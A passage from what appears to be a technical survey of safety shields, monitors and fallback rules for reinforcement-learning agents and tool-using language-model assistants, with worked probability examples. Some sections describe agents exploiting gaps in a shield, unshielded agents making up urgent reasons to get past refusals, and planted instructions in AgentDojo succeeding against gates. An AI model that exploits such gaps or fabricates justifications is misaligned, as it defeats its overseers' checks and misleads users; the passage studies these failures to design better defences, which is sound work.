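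Shielding sped up learning in two of the other three tests, one with a simulated car that had to drive clockwise around a block and one with a water tank. In the water tank test, learners with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the third test, the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but made no difference to the score.

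*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports more recent experiments with the MiniGridSafe toolkit, in which shields also improved performance. Each result is an average over five runs. In the lava test, agents with either risk threshold earned a high reward early in training. The shield made more difference in the grid with the patrolling adversary, where the unshielded agent never learned to evade it and earned little throughout.

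All these shields need a model in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, describe one that learns what it needs during training. Every harmful event has a cost, and the agent starts with a risk budget, which limits the expected total cost. The remaining budget is part of the state, so the learner can see it and plan with it. A separate network, the backup critic, estimates the lowest cost still achievable after each action. If the learner's proposed mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the backup critic rates safest. Without discounting, that action gets the probability

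$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - q},$$

where $t$ is the expected cost of the learner's proposal, $x$ is the remaining budget and $q$ is the cost of the safest action. If these are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02, the shield takes the safest action five times in six and lets the learner have its way the sixth time. The expected cost is then exactly 0.05. Like other limits on total risk, though, the budget applies only to an average.

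The guarantee also depends on the backup critic. If the starting budget $x_0$ is large enough for the safest behaviour, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that

$$\text{expected cost} \leq x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the backup critic's largest error in any state and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. Suppose a permanent fall below the option floor costs one point and can happen only once. The expected cost can then never exceed one, so a bound above 2 guarantees nothing. Reducing the extra term to 0.01 would require an error of at most 0.00005, even in situations the learner has hardly seen. The critic also learns from costs that have actually occurred, so an assistant trained this way on real people would have to harm some of them first.

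The proof that ProSh can find the best policy covers only environments without chance. While the backup critic is learning, the replacement rule keeps changing, so Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence argument doesn't apply. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs for each. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout in two running tasks, and after a few steps in two tasks that involved driving in circles. In the two tasks that required steering around hazards, only one of the other algorithms was reliably safe, but it earned almost no reward, and ProSh was the safest of the rest.

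### Mistakes that stay hidden

A shield can also make its own mistakes harder to correct. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that errors in a shield can rule out actions that are both safe and optimal. The learner never tries these actions, so it never collects the data that would expose the error. When a shield wrongly permits an action, someone can at least observe the consequences.

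For example, suppose the accepted risk is 5% and an action's true risk is 1%. If 1% of trials fail, it takes roughly 940 trials to be 95% confident, by Hoeffding's inequality, that the risk is below 5%. A shield that blocks the action prevents these trials.

Brorholt and colleagues observed that learning can fail because their shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from an unexplored one. In their aircraft task, the agent first found a mediocre route. The data it gathered there made that route look safer than the unexplored ones, so the shield kept the agent on it, although a safer route may have existed.

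Their remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This is acceptable in a simulation, but an assistant that took 100 actions a day for a real person would take about five random ones without protection. Another approach is an optimistic shield, which permits an action until the data show it to be dangerous. If the true risk were 30%, the same inequality would require about 24 trials to show that the risk exceeds 5%, and about seven people would have fallen below the floor by then. It seems better to test blocked actions on copies of a person's files, or in other settings where the assistant can undo the damage.

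A wrongly permitted action can also stay hidden when it removes an option. People may not notice the loss until they want to use the option, whereas a crash is obvious at once. If an assistant cancels a library card and the person doesn't visit the library for eight months, the log records no problem during that time. Developers therefore can't rely on complaints and need a program that regularly tests the options themselves, for instance by restoring a file from a backup.

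### Taking the shield away

Removing the shield after training shows how much a learner depends on it. Könighofer and colleagues trained four agents to play Snake with a reward that encouraged them to cut off the opponent. Two of the shielded agents also lost 100 points for every blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
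|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

With a shield, all four agents did about equally well. Without one, the agent trained with a shield but no penalties lost or tied more than twice as many games as the agent that had never had a shield. Adding penalties closed less than half of that gap. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because the penalties apply to actions that might lead to a collision later, which makes their purpose harder to learn than that of a penalty for an actual collision. They conclude that the shield must stay on after deployment.

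The first row also suggests that designers with a good simulator could train the assistant there without a shield, so that it learns from mistakes that harm nobody, and add the shield before it works for a real person. What the assistant learned would then give that person some protection if the shield failed.

The damage can be much worse than in Snake. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a filter corrected any unsafe movement. After they removed the filter, robots trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes. One reason is the crediting problem from the folder example: many unsafe proposals led to the same safe movement, so the algorithm overrated those proposals. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so they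 had never learned what to do in one. Pre-shields can cause this second problem too, because an assistant that has never seen a person close to the floor has had no practice in helping them back up.

Gadipudi and colleagues addressed both problems. Their algorithm learned only from the movements the robots had actually carried out. They also generated artificial near-collisions, calculated what the filter would do in each, and trained the robots to do the same. After this training, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter. With 16 robots instead of three, 7% of episodes had collisions, compared with 100% when the training left out the artificial near-collisions. An assistant could train in the same way on invented cases of people close to the option floor, but it would also learn any mistakes in the shield.

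Another option is to remove a shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports a test on six tasks in which agents learned with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then lost it. When the shield was switched off suddenly, they broke the rule an average of 1,867 times during 5,000 episodes of learning, compared with 3,153 times for agents that never had a shield. When the probability of applying the shield fell slowly instead, there were 27 violations, and five after learning. Even so, if the agents were assistants for real people, each violation would mean that someone had fallen below the floor.

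Training with a filter can also increase harms that the filter doesn't cover. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter kept simulated cars away from obstacles, but cars trained with it hit the kerb more often than cars trained without it. An assistant that learns with a shield protecting one person's options could similarly develop habits that cost that person money or restrict somebody else.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) remove the shield only where they can prove the trained policy is safe without it. They trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles and examined the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program found situations in which each would collide. In further tests, their collision rates ranged from 0.21 to 0.62% without a shield and were zero with one. Keeping the shield only for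 the unproven situations preserves this safety and saves much of the computing time. But the proof applies to one fixed policy, so an assistant that keeps learning would need a new proof after every change.

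## What the guarantee is worth when the model is wrong

Every guarantee a shield offers is conditional. For a classical shield with an option floor, it has this form:

- If the model allows everything that really happens,
- if no label credits the person with more options than they have,
- if the shield identifies the current state correctly,
- and if the assistant starts inside the winning region,
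- then the person never falls below the floor.

A shield that accepts some risk also needs correct probabilities, and even then it guarantees only that the chance of falling below the floor is at most $\nu$. This guarantee follows mathematically if its conditions hold, but whether they hold depends on the particular flat, office or person.

An accurate model helps a great deal but isn't enough by itself. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that had an exact simulator of the robot it supervised. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of robot controller and test suite. But in one set of 500 episodes, the share rose from 40.4% to only 63.4%, and the filter made seven episodes unsafe that would otherwise have been safe. A filter with a limited horizon can correctly predict a harm too late to prevent it, as with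 the trolley on the long ramp.

### After something the model excludes

Alshiekh and colleagues have a good reason for counting any event the abstraction excludes as a win for the assistant. If such events counted as losses, the environment could win at once by producing one, and the assistant's winning region would be empty.

At run time, the game moves permanently to what the paper calls a "paradise state", which is in the winning region. From then on, no action can take it out of that region, so the shield permits every action.

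Suppose the assistant leaves the trolley in the alcove and a visitor moves it to the side passage. The person can still reach three rooms, so the floor is still met. But the move violates the abstraction, which assumes that a trolley left in the alcove stays there. A shield that followed the construction exactly would now let the assistant push the trolley onto the ramp. This doesn't contradict the proof of correctness, which shows only that the rule cannot be broken before the abstraction fails.

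A plain lookup table would do better in this case. It would have an entry for the trolley in the side passage and would keep blocking the ramp. But its guarantee no longer holds either, because the visitor might push the trolley onto the ramp next time. If the trolley ends up somewhere the table doesn't list, there is nothing to look up. *Towards Responsible AI* describes its own shields' behaviour as "undefined" when the world differs from the model.

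Designers can avoid this by separating two decisions. The program has to count an excluded event as a win when it solves the game, but the running shield doesn't have to relax its restrictions when one occurs. It could instead treat the event as an alarm and permit only a short list of harmless actions until someone corrects the model.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can also block useful behaviour when its assumptions about the environment are false. In its tests on a mine pump and the game Seaquest, agents whose shields repaired their assumptions during the run followed the rules and earned nearly the best possible reward.

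### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Many model errors are less dramatic than a visitor moving the trolley. The model lists the right events but has the wrong probabilities, because someone estimated them from limited data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, builds a shield that allows for this:

1. For every state and action, a program samples what happens next, for instance in a simulator, and counts the outcomes.
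2. It turns each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. It makes the intervals wide enough that all of them together contain the true values with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.
3. The intervals define a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probabilities for each state and action instead of a single distribution. An imaginary adversary picks the worst of them at every step.
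4. For every state, the program computes the lowest risk of breaking the rule that the assistant can guarantee against this adversary.

If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that the intervals allow, that lowest risk is

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

with $\beta(s) = 1$ wherever the rule is already broken.

While the assistant runs, the shield keeps a violation budget $y$, which starts at the accepted risk $\nu$. With each action, the assistant also submits a plan $v$ that assigns a new budget to every possible next state. No state may receive less than its $\beta$, and the shield permits the action only if

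$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,v(s') \leq y.$$

If the assistant chooses among several actions at random, the average over those actions has to stay within the budget.

For example, suppose an assistant may move a person's files to a new storage service, and a failed move puts the person permanently below the floor. In 1,000 trial moves, three failed, so the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.06% to 0.87%. If the accepted total risk is 1%, a shield that uses the upper end of that interval permits one move. If the move succeeds, the remaining risk budget is about 0.13%, which is too small for a second move. A shield that used the best estimate of 0.3% would permit three moves, and if the true rate were 0.87%, the total risk would be 2.6%.

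The budget plan also avoids the two-letter dilemma, in which no shield that saw only the current letter could both keep the total risk within the limit and allow every safe policy. The assistant has to divide the budget between the landlord's letter and the bank's before either arrives, so it can't use the full budget for both. The paper's implementation is less flexible than its theory because it adds the same margin to the minimum budget of every next state, which is simpler but rules out some safe plans.

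The paper proves four theorems about this shield. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that the shield permits keeps the risk at or below $\nu$, and the shield always leaves the assistant a permitted choice. For every policy that is safe in the robust MDP, the shield permits one that earns almost as much reward, or exactly as much if the program has computed $\beta$ exactly. The other two theorems extend these results to the real environment, with the same confidence as the intervals.

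Safety holds however little data there is, provided the program can build a shield at all. The result about reward needs far more. With $\beta$ computed exactly, the loss of reward is at most a fraction

$$\frac{\eta H}{\kappa + \eta H}$$

of the whole range of possible returns. Here $\eta$ is the largest distance between the true probabilities and any that the intervals allow, $H$ is a bound on the expected number of steps until it is settled whether the rule will break, and $\kappa$ is how far the safest policy stays below the accepted risk. With $\eta = 0.001$, $H = 200$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the fraction is 95%, so the theorem promises almost nothing. To bring it down to 10%, $\eta$ would have to be below 0.000006. An assistant that works for someone for years may never reach a point where the matter is settled, which makes $H$ larger still.

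### What the experiments can show

The experiments used two versions each of three simulated tasks: a media stream whose buffer should not run empty, a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. The learners trained under four shields. One had the exact probabilities. The other three relied on 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Of these, one used single best estimates and two used intervals with an overall confidence of 95%, one with and one without advance knowledge of which transitions exist.

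Both interval shields met the required level of safety whenever the program could build them. With few samples, they were very cautious and reduced the agent's reward, but with more data their results approached those of the shield with exact probabilities. The shield using best estimates often allowed a high reward early on, but it frequently missed the safety requirement when data was scarce. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. A developer would then have to collect more data or, with less effort, accept more risk.

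These measurements are weaker evidence for the interval shields than they look, because each uses only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. If all 15 episodes are safe, the 95% interval for the true rate of violations reaches 22%, and 45 safe episodes would only lower this to 8%. The tests can expose a shield that fails often, as they did with best estimates, but the case for the interval shields depends mainly on the proof.

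A developer may also have only old records and no simulator. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds intervals from a fixed dataset and permits an action only if the worst-case risk of taking it, and then behaving as safely as possible, stays below a threshold. On four benchmarks, with each experiment run 1,000 times, shielded methods did better than unshielded ones when data was scarce, especially in the worst runs. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. On a grid of ice with holes, small datasets produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

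Galesloot and colleagues mostly infer safety from reward. Unsafe states carry negative rewards in their benchmarks, so a negative total proves that a policy is sometimes unsafe. A policy with a positive total may still be unsafe at times, since enough successes can outweigh an occasional disaster. Like a δ-shield, their shield ignores risks the agent has already taken.

### How much a clean record proves

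Suppose an assistant has performed an action 1,000 times and nobody has lost an option. The upper end of the 95% interval is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/1000} \approx 0.0037,$$

so the action could still cause a loss 0.37% of the time. If the assistant performs it 200 times, the worst-case risk is $1 - (1-0.0037)^{200}$, or about 52%. It would take roughly 73,000 trials without a single loss to bring the risk over 200 steps below 1%.

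These figures are for one interval. If the model has 10,000 transitions and all the intervals must hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to be wider. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is then 1.3% per step, and the worst-case risk over 200 steps is 92%. Getting the 200-step risk below 1% takes about 257,000 clean trials of that action.

The number of trials needed also depends on the statistical method, especially for rare losses. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple, and note that tighter methods exist. Suppose there are 10,000 transitions and the overall confidence is 90%, as in their work. If a loss never occurs in the trials, showing that its probability is below 1% takes about 61,000 trials with Hoeffding's inequality and about 1,200 with a Clopper–Pearson interval.

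The confidence level and the accepted risk also add up. With a confidence of 0.95 and an accepted risk of 0.01, the intervals may be wrong 5% of the time, and then nothing limits the risk. The overall bound is therefore

$$0.05 \cdot 1 + 0.95 \cdot 0.01 = 0.0595,$$

or about 6%. A developer who advertised the 1% alone would be leaving out most of the possible failures. Fortunately, confidence is cheap. In the example with 10,000 transitions, going from 95 to 99.9% takes only about 30% more trials and lowers the overall bound to 1.1%.

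No amount of data can show that an event is impossible. A storage service that has never lost a file in a million moves may still lose one in ten million. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore lets developers assume either a complete map of the transitions that exist, which Galesloot and colleagues also require, or a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every existing transition. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, 1,000 trials that all have the same outcome are enough to exclude every other outcome at 95% confidence, again for one interval. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$, it takes about 3,700 such trials.

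Either assumption may be reasonable for a computer game, whose code someone can read. In a person's life, some of the worst events, such as a bank mistakenly freezing an account on the day the rent is due, are far rarer than one in a thousand. Assuming a minimum probability then means assuming that such events don't happen.

### People who change

The adversary in a robust MDP can choose different probabilities after every step, so the guarantee still holds if a person's behaviour varies within the intervals. The guarantee can fail if the behaviour moves outside them. More data can make this more likely, because a long, stable record narrows the intervals.

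Suppose a person overlooks the key on its hook on 3% of mornings, and the accepted risk is 5%. After 100 mornings with three misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.6 to 8.5%. Because the upper end exceeds 5%, the shield doesn't let the assistant leave the key there. After 1,000 mornings with 30 misses, the interval has narrowed to 2.0 to 4.3%, and the shield allows it. If the person's eyesight then deteriorates and the rate rises to 6%, the real risk exceeds the limit even though every calculation was correct. The wider interval includes 6%, but a shield that kept using it would have forbidden the hook from the start.

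Designers could deliberately widen the intervals for human behaviour and keep the intervals for doors and lifts at the widths the data suggest. They would have to judge how much width to add, because past data can't show how much people will change.

### Labels that miss what matters

All these theorems take the set of unsafe states as given. With an option floor, that set comes from the labels, so any mistake in the labels carries over to the guarantee.

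If the labels never exceed the true number of options by more than $e$, a shield can guarantee a floor of $c$ by enforcing a floor of $c + e$. A program could also calculate each label from the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, then the labels are not too high and the risk estimates are not too low. Both follow from the same condition, so combining them doesn't lower the confidence level. Nobody seems to have built this, though it would be a small extension of the published methods.

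Neither approach helps when the measure leaves something out. Suppose the labels count the places a person can get to, and the assistant shares the person's calendar with a former partner they are trying to avoid. The person can still get to all the same places, so the count doesn't change, but they may no longer dare to go. The transition data match the model perfectly, so no statistical test would reveal the problem, and the only way to find it is to ask the person.

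### States the shield gets wrong

A shield looks up which actions to allow in the estimated current state, and that estimate can be wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) handles such errors by giving the shield several candidate states. A technique called conformal prediction uses examples whose true state is known to decide how many candidates to list, so that the list includes the true state with a chosen probability. The shield permits only actions that are acceptable in every candidate state.

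If an assistant can't tell whether a person's mobile phone works, such a shield would stop it from cancelling the landline. But sometimes no action suits every candidate. Suppose a person has two SIM cards, both about to expire, and can afford to renew only one. If the assistant doesn't know which card is in the phone, renewing either could be the wrong choice, and so could waiting.

Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck. They tested their shield on a simulated robot that had to follow the centre line of an airport taxiway by camera, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but much more likely to get stuck. At the highest settings, it completed its run less often than with an ordinary shield, under which it never got stuck.

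Even 99.5% is modest for an assistant that makes many observations. If mistakes were independent, there would be a 39% chance of the true state being missing from the list at least once in 100 observations. The guaranteed rate also applies only to situations like those in the examples. Scarbro and colleagues took their examples from a robot placed at random on the taxiway, but a shield changes which situations come up. They suggest collecting new examples with the shield on and repeating the calculation, but have not yet tried it.

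### Searching for the shield's mistakes

A small error rate can be misleading when an assistant chooses among many actions. Suppose a shield wrongly permits 1% of harmful actions, each independently of the others. If 100 harmful actions are available, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

With 459 harmful actions it is 99%.

The damage this does depends on how the assistant chooses its actions. Suppose there are also 900 harmless actions, all permitted. An assistant that picked a permitted action at random would pick a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. But harmful actions are often shortcuts. If each of them earns more reward than any harmless one, an assistant that maximizes reward will take a harmful action whenever the shield lets one through, which is 63% of the time. The assistant doesn't need to intend harm or even have a concept of the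 shield for this to happen.

Assuming that the mistakes are independent is unfavourable to the shield here. Mistakes with a common cause, such as a model that treats every deletion from a shared folder as reversible, tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the shield permits either all 100 harmful actions or none, and the probability of a gap is only 1%. But once the assistant finds such a gap, it can use it repeatedly.

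An assistant finds a shield's mistakes faster with a pre-shield, which reveals all of them for the current state at once, than with a post-shield, where it has to find them by proposing actions. A developer could slow that search by having the post-shield stop the assistant after, say, 20 blocked proposals for the same task and ask a person to look.

Intervals that hold jointly are a more principled defence. If each interval held with 95% confidence only by itself, about 5% of them would be wrong, and an assistant could find and exploit those. With 95% confidence that all of them are right, it doesn't matter how many actions the assistant searches. The intervals in the example with 10,000 transitions are wider because they hold jointly. They don't protect against wrong labels or missing events, which an assistant could still find and exploit.

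### Margins, monitors and fallbacks

A designer who expects the model to be wrong can leave a safety margin, watch for signs of error, or prepare a fallback action. The table shows how much each helps with the errors described above.

| What is wrong | Safety margin | Monitor | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss is likelier than estimated | Helps if wide enough | Raises an alarm eventually | Helps after the alarm |
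| The model excludes an event that happens | No help | Raises an alarm the first time | Helps if the first time isn't fatal |
| The person changes | Helps with small changes | Slow if the behaviour is rare | Helps after the alarm |
| The shield confuses two states | Helps if it considers both | Raises an alarm if the predictions fail | Asking the person may settle it |
| The labels leave something out | No help | No alarm | Helps only if the person can trigger it |

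Margins work immediately, but they reduce the assistant's freedom. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start their agent with a budget somewhat below the real limit to allow for errors in the learned cost estimates. But their bound grows so quickly with these errors that the margin needed for even a tiny error can use up an entire accepted risk of 1%. They suggest adjusting the margin to the accuracy of the estimates. *When World Models Lie* (2026) similarly adapts a robot's safety filter to the prediction errors its world model has made so far.

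Monitors check the model against what happens. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that starts with one unit of play money and bets on each next event. No bet may have a positive expected profit under any probability the model allows. If the model is right, the chance that the money reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs, so reaching 20 triggers the alarm.

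In one of their examples, the model gives an agent's move to the right a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 on success and by 0.4 on failure is fair under that model, because its average payout is at most 0.995. If wind raises the real success rate to 0.95, the money grows by about 4.5% per step and reaches 20 after roughly 67 moves.

The method doesn't assume that the environment stays the same, which makes it suitable for people. Kurečka and colleagues tested several monitors on 925 combinations of environment, error and model, with runs of 10,000 steps. False alarms stayed below 5% throughout. The best general-purpose monitor missed 5% of the mismatches detected by a monitor that knew the truth, while two earlier designs missed 16% and 22%.

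How quickly a monitor raised the alarm depended on its inputs. In a row of 13 cells with wind, a monitor that learned about each cell separately took about 2,100 steps. One that used the agent's coordinates could pool evidence from all the cells and took about 350. A monitor for a person could likewise pool evidence about missed keys, missed appointments and unread messages, in case they have a common cause.

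Even so, monitoring may be far too slow for rare mistakes that can happen at most once a day. The person's rate of overlooking the key has risen to 6%, when the model allows up to 4.3%. Even a monitor given the new rate in advance, and using the best possible bet, would need about 900 mornings, or two and a half years, to trigger the alarm. By then, the person would probably have left without the key more than 50 times.

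An alarm is useful only if the system responds to it sensibly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that runtime assurance, which switches from a learned controller to a trusted backup, needs both the backup and a condition for switching. The survey also stresses the value of a separate check when the planner and its model of the world share an error. Many fallbacks lack this independence. When no action satisfies the threshold, Galesloot and colleagues' shield permits the one that comes closest, along with any others nearly as good. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield takes the action it estimates to be safest. Both shields rank actions using the same model or estimates that may have caused the problem.

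Stopping needs no ranking, and it is often the right choice for a robot or a taxiing aircraft. But it can be a serious problem for a person who relies on an assistant. If the assistant has just removed a lock to replace it, stopping leaves a room closed or a front door open. If the person can't open doors without help, stopping locks them in. The fallback may then take away more options than the error that triggered it. With a false alarm rate of up to 5% per person, as many as 50 of 1,000 people could also lose their assistant's help for no reason.

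Experiments can measure this loss if they record it separately. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested filters that brake whenever they refuse an action. They recorded how often the agent reached its goal, how often it touched a wall or a block, and how often it did neither within 60 actions. For the figures on goals and braking, they used only the 109 of 150 episodes in which the start and the goal lay on the same side of the block, so that an impossible task would not count against the filter. A trial of an option shield could similarly count how often someone needed help that the assistant could have given but the fallback withheld.

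For people who depend on an assistant, the fallback should therefore be a reduced service rather than a full shutdown. The designer and the person could agree in advance on a few tasks that continue after an alarm, such as opening doors on request, calling for help and finishing any job that would leave the person worse off if left half done. For example, an assistant that has removed a lock can fit the new one before handing over to a human. These tasks should be tested separately and rely on as little of the shield's model as possible.

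## Shields for software assistants that use tools

The shields described so far mostly supervise agents that choose among a few actions in a world someone has modelled. A language-model assistant that handles a person's mail, files and payments acts by writing tool calls instead. Each call names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a payee and an amount, and an argument can be almost any text or number. The shield also can't look up the state of the world, so it must decide whether the next call may run using only a record of the user's request, the calls so far and their results.

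No complete model of the effects of a software assistant's actions exists, because nobody can list everything that might follow from, say, an email to a landlord. Most shields for such assistants therefore enforce rules about the record, such as "no payment to a payee the user hasn't confirmed". A shield can do more where a simulator exists. The one in *SiLR* (2026) runs each proposed call in a shadow simulation before it takes effect. But it checks only one step ahead, which would not have kept the trolley off the ramp.

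### Rules extracted from written policies

Many organizations already have written rules for the work they hand to assistants. A manual for business travel might require a distance check before any booking, forbid flights under 500 km, and allow business class only if the reason is urgent and economy is full. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, turn such a manual into a shield:

1. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic and into conditions on the arguments of calls. Another model invents test runs and labels each one as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the verdicts of the draft rules, and the models revise their work until the two agree or they run out of rounds.
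2. A program converts the temporal rules into a game. For every position, it marks the tools that would break a rule, now or unavoidably later, and the tools that would make progress.
3. While the assistant works, a further language model, the labeller, turns free text in the request and the tool results into fixed labels. A program then checks each proposed call against the rules.

The game resembles the one for the water tank, but its positions record only which requirements are still unmet. The shield can therefore check whether the rules could still be satisfied after a tool call, but it doesn't predict the call's effects on the world.

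MENTOR also tracks open duties. If the user asked for a trip, the booking stays open until a tool result confirms it, and the shield blocks the call that ends the task until then. When the shield blocks a call, it returns the rule it applied and a call that it would allow. With open-weight models, it can also suppress unsafe tool names as the model writes them, a method adapted from *Follow the STARs*.

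*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants in cars. One policy requires an assistant that turns on the air conditioning to close any window that is more than 20% open. If the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10% open, the compiled rule produces two duties, one for each of the first two windows.

Anand and colleagues had agents attempt every task five times. The table shows the share of tasks that two commercial models completed in line with the manual, without and with the shield.

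| Tasks | Model | Correct in all five runs | Correct in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% → 77% | 81% → 85% |
| Operations | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% → 72% | 89% → 85% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | GPT-5.4 mini | 49% → 63% | 95% → 86% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% → 72% | 88% → 86% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% → 40% | 61% → 63% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% → 26% | 42% → 60% |
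| Airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% → 61% | 73% → 70% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 64% | 75% → 70% |

Both models became more consistent on every set of tasks. However, in five of the eight rows, the number of tasks completed at least once fell. The shield, or a mistake in its rules, may have made a few tasks impossible, but with only 43 to 57 tasks per set, these drops could be due to chance.

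Guards that block actions without giving advice can disrupt an agent's work more than guards that give it. In one test, the user asked for business class without an urgent reason. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misapplied a rule about asking the user for confirmation.

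Unshielded agents often responded to a refusal by making up an urgent reason. MENTOR accepts such a reason only if the user gave it. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) likewise relies on tool results and the user's messages, never on the assistant's own claims. A shield for options needs to follow the same rule. For example, it should count a backup only once the storage service confirms it.

Rules about arguments also expose errors that a benchmark can miss. In a set of patient-registration tasks, the benchmark didn't check the arguments of calls. In 68% of the runs scored as successes for the unshielded model Qwen3, the agent had registered the patient with details that didn't match its own earlier lookups. With the shield, none of the runs scored as successes had this error.

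MENTOR's guarantee covers only the formal rules. Agreement on the test runs suggests that these rules match the manual but doesn't prove it, and the labeller can label a text wrongly. With GPT-4.1 as labeller, shielded Qwen3 completed 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks correctly in all three runs. With five weaker labellers, it completed only 2 to 7%, far less than with no shield. MENTOR also doesn't check anything the assistant writes to the user.

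### What a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that must decide whether to allow an irreversible call before it takes effect. Such a gate can enforce a rule without interfering with compliant runs if and only if every violation shows up after a finite number of steps and the gate can tell from the record whether the next call would cause one.

A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions, and so does "send nothing after the user revokes access". The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may be stopping an assistant that would have confirmed. Requiring the confirmation before the payment solves the problem.

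MENTOR's open duties work for a similar reason. The shield can't make an assistant book a flight, but it can keep the task from ending without a booking. An assistant may still keep trying without success, and in the tests above the shield stopped blocking the end of the task after 25 calls.

Ray also proves that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can decide for every set of rules whether it could ever block anything. Rules built from caps and revocations avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep a shield's rule language simple.

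A rule such as "never email personal information to unapproved recipients" is harder to enforce, because a person or a model has to judge the text. Ray tested gates that use a language model as the judge on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which some of what the agent reads contains planted instructions. Without a gate, the planted instructions succeeded in 45 of 949 episodes. A strict gate reduced that to 4, but it stopped 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate stopped 12% of calls, and task success was 24.3%, but the planted instructions still succeeded in 30 episodes.

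Blocking a tool call also changes what the agent does next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five other attacks succeeded only with the gate. So developers can't work out a gate's effect just by applying it to records of earlier runs.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

A gate that responds only to a forbidden call may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe from its current state. It describes each state by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. A program counts how often each combination of answers follows another in recorded runs. These counts give a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. When the estimated probability of staying safe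 falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks and on driving, not on mail or payments. The household results show how much work safety can cost:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
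| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the strictest stopping rule, at least 87% of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. Warning the agent at 0.9 was safer and more useful than stopping it at 0.5. This result and MENTOR's suggest that an assistant should learn why a shield intervenes.

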